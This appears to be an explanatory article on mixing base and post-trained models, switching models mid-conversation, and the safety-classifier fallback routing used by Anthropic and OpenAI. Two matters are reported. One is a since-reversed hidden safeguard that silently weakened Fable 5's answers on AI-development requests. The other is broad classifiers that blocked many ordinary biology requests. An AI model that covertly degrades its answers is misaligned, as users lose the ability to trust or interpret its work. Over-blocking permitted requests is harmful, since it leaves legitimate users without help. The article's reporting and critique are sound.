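| The innkeeper kept a | dog (0.08) | watchful (0.60) | Base model writes "ferret" |
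| The innkeeper kept a ferret | in (0.35) | in (0.55) | Post-trained model writes "in" |
| The innkeeper kept a ferret in | the (0.50) | the (0.75) | Post-trained model writes "the" |
| The innkeeper kept a ferret in the | cellar (0.12) | kitchen (0.45) | Base model writes "till" |
| The innkeeper kept a ferret in the till | and (0.20) | full stop (0.65) | Post-trained model writes a full stop |

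Without the base model, the innkeeper would probably have smiled. The last row shows that the punctuation rule takes priority, since the base model's highest probability is below 0.3. This rule would not help the writer who wants to avoid em dashes, because it leaves punctuation to the model that overuses them.

An earlier method used the base model for the opposite purpose. In *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect names, dates and other details where variation is harmful, then had the base model generate them. This raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on trivia questions from 82.5% to 88.0%. The base model alone reached 91.4% when it was given five examples and always chose its most likely token.

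### Gains in variety and losses in quality

Wang and colleagues first compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests. In ten attempts, the base version gave an average of 8.1 answers with different meanings, and the post-trained version gave 2.6. But a model trained to score quality rated the base version's answers 1.3 and the post-trained version's 7.6.

They then plotted diversity against quality at different settings and measured the area under each curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. BACo averaged 0.40 across three sets of tasks and many pairs of measures, compared with 0.19 for the post-trained model at various temperatures. Nudging, an earlier method that inserts some of the post-trained model's words into a base model's answer, averaged 0.26.

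The choice of router mattered less than the choice of models. On one benchmark, switching at random scored 0.45 and the best router scored 0.47, although the best router had a larger advantage in variety of meaning. Combining two post-trained models scored only 0.01. With OLMo-2 models on the same benchmark, Nudging outscored BACo, 0.28 to 0.24.

Human judges preferred BACo, but the comparison favoured it. Four people with a background in language models rated its quality at 4.0 out of 5 on one set of prompts, compared with 2.8 for the post-trained model, and found its answers more varied in 79% of comparisons. The researchers had adjusted both systems to similar automatic quality scores. In one published example, the post-trained model ran at temperature 1.45, and two of its three emails ended in gibberish. The ratings are therefore good evidence that BACo adds variety with less loss of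 quality than a high temperature causes, but not that it writes better than a post-trained model at normal settings.

Using the base model more can also make answers shorter and less complete. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the post-trained model alone wrote 146 tokens. With a simpler router at a threshold of 0.6, BACo wrote 59 and stopped just after introducing a boy with a ball. To prevent this, the software ends an answer only when ending is the post-trained model's first choice, but some answers still stop too soon.

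### Practical limits

Running two models roughly doubles the computation for each token. On one graphics processor, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer and used 29.2 gibibytes of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 gibibytes for the post-trained model alone. Better engineering could reduce the delay.

The models' tokenisers, which split text into tokens, must also be compatible. If one model writes half of a word that the other would split differently, the result may be nonsense. BACo therefore switches only between words. Even a base model and its post-trained version can differ in how they handle punctuation and rare words, and models from different companies would probably differ more.

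The best router also needs the base model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide. A router that uses only the proposed words works without them, but each model must still continue text that the other has written, which services that reject prefills do not allow.

Many post-trained models have no public base version to pair with, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, one of the small open models Ansari tested. Even a released base model may already have some of the tendencies the user wants to avoid. Of the 16 base models in Ansari's main analysis, the four that chose numbers least evenly were all Qwen models. Synthetic pretraining data could explain this, as it might explain Qwen2.5's sensitivity to hints, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B was among the most even.

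## Switching models in the middle of a conversation

Combining two models word by word takes special software, but anyone can switch models between messages. A writer whose assistant keeps using em dashes might pick another model from the menu and continue the same conversation. The second model may not share the first one's priors, but it starts from text that reflects them. Providers also switch models, sometimes to replace the chosen model's usual answer with a more cautious one.

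### What the second model inherits

Because a chat model receives the whole conversation with every message, the second model reads the first model's replies as its own earlier turns. It inherits their wording, layout, mistakes and commitments. Nothing in the text normally marks the switch, and models rarely point out inserted text unless someone asks.

A model that takes over a conversation can strongly inherit the previous model's style. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained classifiers to recognise which of 11 models had written a reply. In eight-turn conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the first four replies and another model took over. When that model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one classifier identified its first reply as not Sonnet's 72% of the time, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the rate fell from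 87% to 54%.

Across ten pairs of models, the handoff raised the classifier's logit for the first model by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by almost 700. The shift was nearly as large six turns later, but only 1.5 when the user moved on to an unrelated task. The second model was imitating the earlier replies more than copying them. Much of the shift disappeared when a third model paraphrased those replies, and when the paraphrase was in the third model's style, the next reply moved towards that style. The dashes may therefore continue after the writer switches models, although Tian measured overall style, not dashes in particular.

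The first model's reasoning is often lost in the switch, because only certain other models can read a Claude model's encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the other Claude models' reasoning, but one that moves from Fable 5.2 to an earlier model loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. The second model then receives the conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Anthropic notes that if the conversation returns to the first model, that model can read its old reasoning again, as long as the developer has kept it.

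A model's replies also become context for its later ones, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites evidence that this context can bias what follows. A fair test of switching therefore has to compare each switched conversation with one in which the second model wrote every reply.

### Nine models in both orders

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues made this comparison in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (March 2026), using nine models from five companies. They paired every model with every other in both orders, for 72 handoffs. In each handoff, the first model wrote every reply except the last, which the second model wrote.

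effect of switching = score when A starts and B finishes − score when B writes everything

The study used 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and later questions depend on earlier ones. The score is the word overlap between the last answer and a reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user makes three requests that add constraints, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them.

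Switching models had a statistically significant effect in 16 of the 72 handoffs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each. Of these 34 effects, 25 were improvements. The table shows the largest gain and loss on each test, in percentage points, along with the result when the same two models were used in the reverse order.

| Test | Model that starts | Model that finishes | Effect of switching | Effect in the reverse order |
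|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 | −3.5 |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 | +9.6 |
| CoQA | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | +4.2 | −2.1 |
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |

GPT-5-nano, a small model, appears in every row. It did better when another model started the conversation well, and other models did worse when GPT-5-nano started it poorly. The first model's skill can't fully explain these changes. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 34.3% on Multi-IF alone, barely above GPT-5-nano's 33.3%, yet GPT-5-nano gained 12.1 points when Qwen started the conversation. GPT-5-nano gained at least six points whichever other model started, so it may have particular trouble continuing from its own replies. The Multi-IF score also reflects how well the first model met the early constraints, so part of any gain may come from the first model's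 replies.

On CoQA, all six switches among GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 stayed within 1.3 points of the baseline. Khraishi and colleagues attribute this small effect to conventions shared within the GPT-5 family. On Multi-IF, however, GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when GPT-5.2 started the conversation and 9.6 when GPT-5-mini did.

The losses on CoQA are surprising because the second model still had the passage and could have checked it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treated the earlier answers as settled, for example about which person a pronoun referred to, but they did not test this directly.

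They also found that a sum of two terms, one for the model that starts and one for the model that finishes, explained 70% of the variation between handoffs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. Between the two tests, the starting models' terms had a correlation of about 0.6, and the finishing models' terms only about 0.2. A developer can therefore more reliably predict which models leave a helpful conversation for the next model than which models continue a conversation well. They switched models only at the last reply and set reasoning effort to low where the model allowed it. The models predate the current generation.

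### The handoff tax

A model that takes over halfway through a long task inherits more mistakes but also has more time to correct them. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves over many steps. It paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

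The table shows the results after the stronger model took over, averaged over seven switching points. It includes only tasks that the cheaper model had not finished before the switch.

| Condition | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
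| Switch, keeping the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Switch, with a summary by the cheaper model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Switch, keeping edited files but no history | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Abandon the attempt and restart with the stronger model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

When the stronger model took over with the full history, it recovered less than half of its advantage over the cheaper one. This loss, together with the extra cost, is the handoff tax. Restarting with the stronger model was more successful than continuing for both the Claude and GPT pairs, though it cost less for the Claude pair and more for the GPT pair. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from separate runs of each model, so the restart success rates are by definition those of the stronger model alone.

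Removing the history raised the success rate by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, and both gains were statistically significant. The edited files stayed the same, so the record of the cheaper model's work must have lowered the stronger model's success rate. A summary reduced costs for both pairs but clearly improved success only for Claude. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only slightly, from 69.3% to 70.5%.

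The history helped in the other direction. When Haiku took over tasks that Opus had started, it solved 65.6% with the full history and 60.9% with only the edited files, compared with 54.6% when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Luna also did worse without Sol's history.

Opus and Sol recovered more of their advantage after early switches than after later ones (57% versus 39% for Opus, and 44% versus 30% for Sol). When the cheaper model took over, Haiku did better after a late switch than an early one, while Luna did about equally well after both.

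The pattern was different in conversations, which Ganz and colleagues tested with 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time and only the final reply counts. In the Claude pair, switching to the stronger model recovered 86% of its advantage, while switching to the cheaper model preserved only 31%. The request is incomplete until the last message, so the model that answers last has the greatest influence. The timing of the switch mostly had little effect on success, but on coding tasks Opus scored 88% when it took over after the first message and 80% when it wrote only the final reply. In a web research test, Sol recovered 96% of its advantage when given the full history, though this cost more than restarting.

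These experiments measured task success, not whether a model kept an unwanted habit, and ran each task only once per condition. Together with Tian's paraphrases, they suggest that the writer with the dashes should start a new conversation and give the second model a neutral summary, or just the notes and facts it needs. Pasting in the full draft would carry over the old style.

### When a classifier changes the model

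Several Claude models work alongside safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check for subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the system can try the same request on another Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Developers have to turn this on, but Anthropic's own apps do it by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked biology requests currently go from Fable to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning do not go to a second model.

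The second model's input depends on how much of the answer the user has already seen when the classifier blocks the first model. If the first model hasn't written anything, the second model gets only the conversation so far. If the user's screen shows the answer as it is written, the second model also gets the visible text and continues from there. If the software delivers only complete answers, it discards the partial text and the second model starts afresh. The second model always works without the first one's reasoning, because none of the permitted replacements can read it.

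Later messages often stay with the second model. The developer service records which model answered and sends further messages straight to it for about an hour. The blocked request is still in the conversation, so the first model's classifier would probably block the next message too, and the developer might have to pay for the failed attempt. In the apps, the second model stays selected in the menu until the user changes it. Changing back can cause another block for the same reason, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so the cause may not be anything the user typed.

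Each model keeps its own safeguards after a switch, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the second model may also block the request. If every permitted model declines, the user receives the last model's refusal. Anthropic chooses replacements that are less capable in the blocked subject, so they can answer harmless questions at lower risk. Switching therefore helps someone whose ordinary biology question triggers a broad filter, but it does not make a prohibited request acceptable.

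Many ordinary questions triggered the classifier. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms but thought misuse could cause catastrophic harm, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, an improved classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

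Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal, along with an early figure showing that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. It also describes the filters as apparently quite sensitive. That is compatible with the 95% figure because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity. A biologist would have seen fallbacks much more often.

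### Sensitive messages in ChatGPT

Anthropic's fallback usually replaces a blocked answer, while ChatGPT's safety routing can replace an answer that the chosen model would have given, which lets OpenAI override that model's tendencies. OpenAI announced the plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, as part of an effort to respond better to people in distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* reports that OpenAI chose reasoning models because, according to the company, their training makes them safer, more consistent and harder to manipulate.

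By late September, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it chooses a model for each message. When a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional subject, the system may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such subjects. A user who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get one reply from a model with different tendencies. That model would still have GPT-4o's earlier replies in its context and might copy some of their style, which would weaken the intended change.

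Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many subscribers were angry because they were paying for a particular model but could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. Some argued that adults should be able to choose the model that suits them. According to Turley, ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users would first have to suspect a switch to think of asking.

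Changing the default model can reduce the need to switch. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described how the company had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Retraining avoids a handoff, but it changes the model for everyone. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users who preferred it could no longer choose it there.

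### From silent changes to visible ones

Programmers had similar complaints. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes a system that sends traffic with signs of a cyberattack to the less capable GPT-5.2. It acknowledges that the system may catch legitimate work, and that at first only a test version of one program told users about the switch. With the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead lets users wait or retry with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna when a request needs an extra safety check, and promises not to switch models silently through this control. Other safeguards still apply to Luna.

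Anthropic's most disputed safeguard limited Fable 5 without switching to another model. Willison (2026) quotes the model's system card, a safety document, which described hidden limits on requests about developing advanced language models. The system would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Developers use the same methods to override a model's priors, but here the user would not know about them. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the safeguard as a silent downgrade to a weaker model, but the system card states that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

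Willison objected that Fable would silently give worse answers to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals. Hidden limits also make a model's mistakes harder to interpret, because an engineer who gets a poor answer about training software cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or was deliberately weakened. The engineer may waste days on bad advice. A visible switch at least shows the engineer where to look for the cause.

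Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised. In a statement quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had allowed a quick release with few false alarms. Anthropic now considered this the wrong trade-off. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time.

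The restriction itself remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's terms forbid using its models to build competing ones, and that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The Claude apps now show a notice when the model changes and label each fallback answer with the model that wrote it. Developers get a marker at the point of the switch. When later messages go straight to the second model, the responses have no marker but still name the model, so a developer's software has to check the name each time. App users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.
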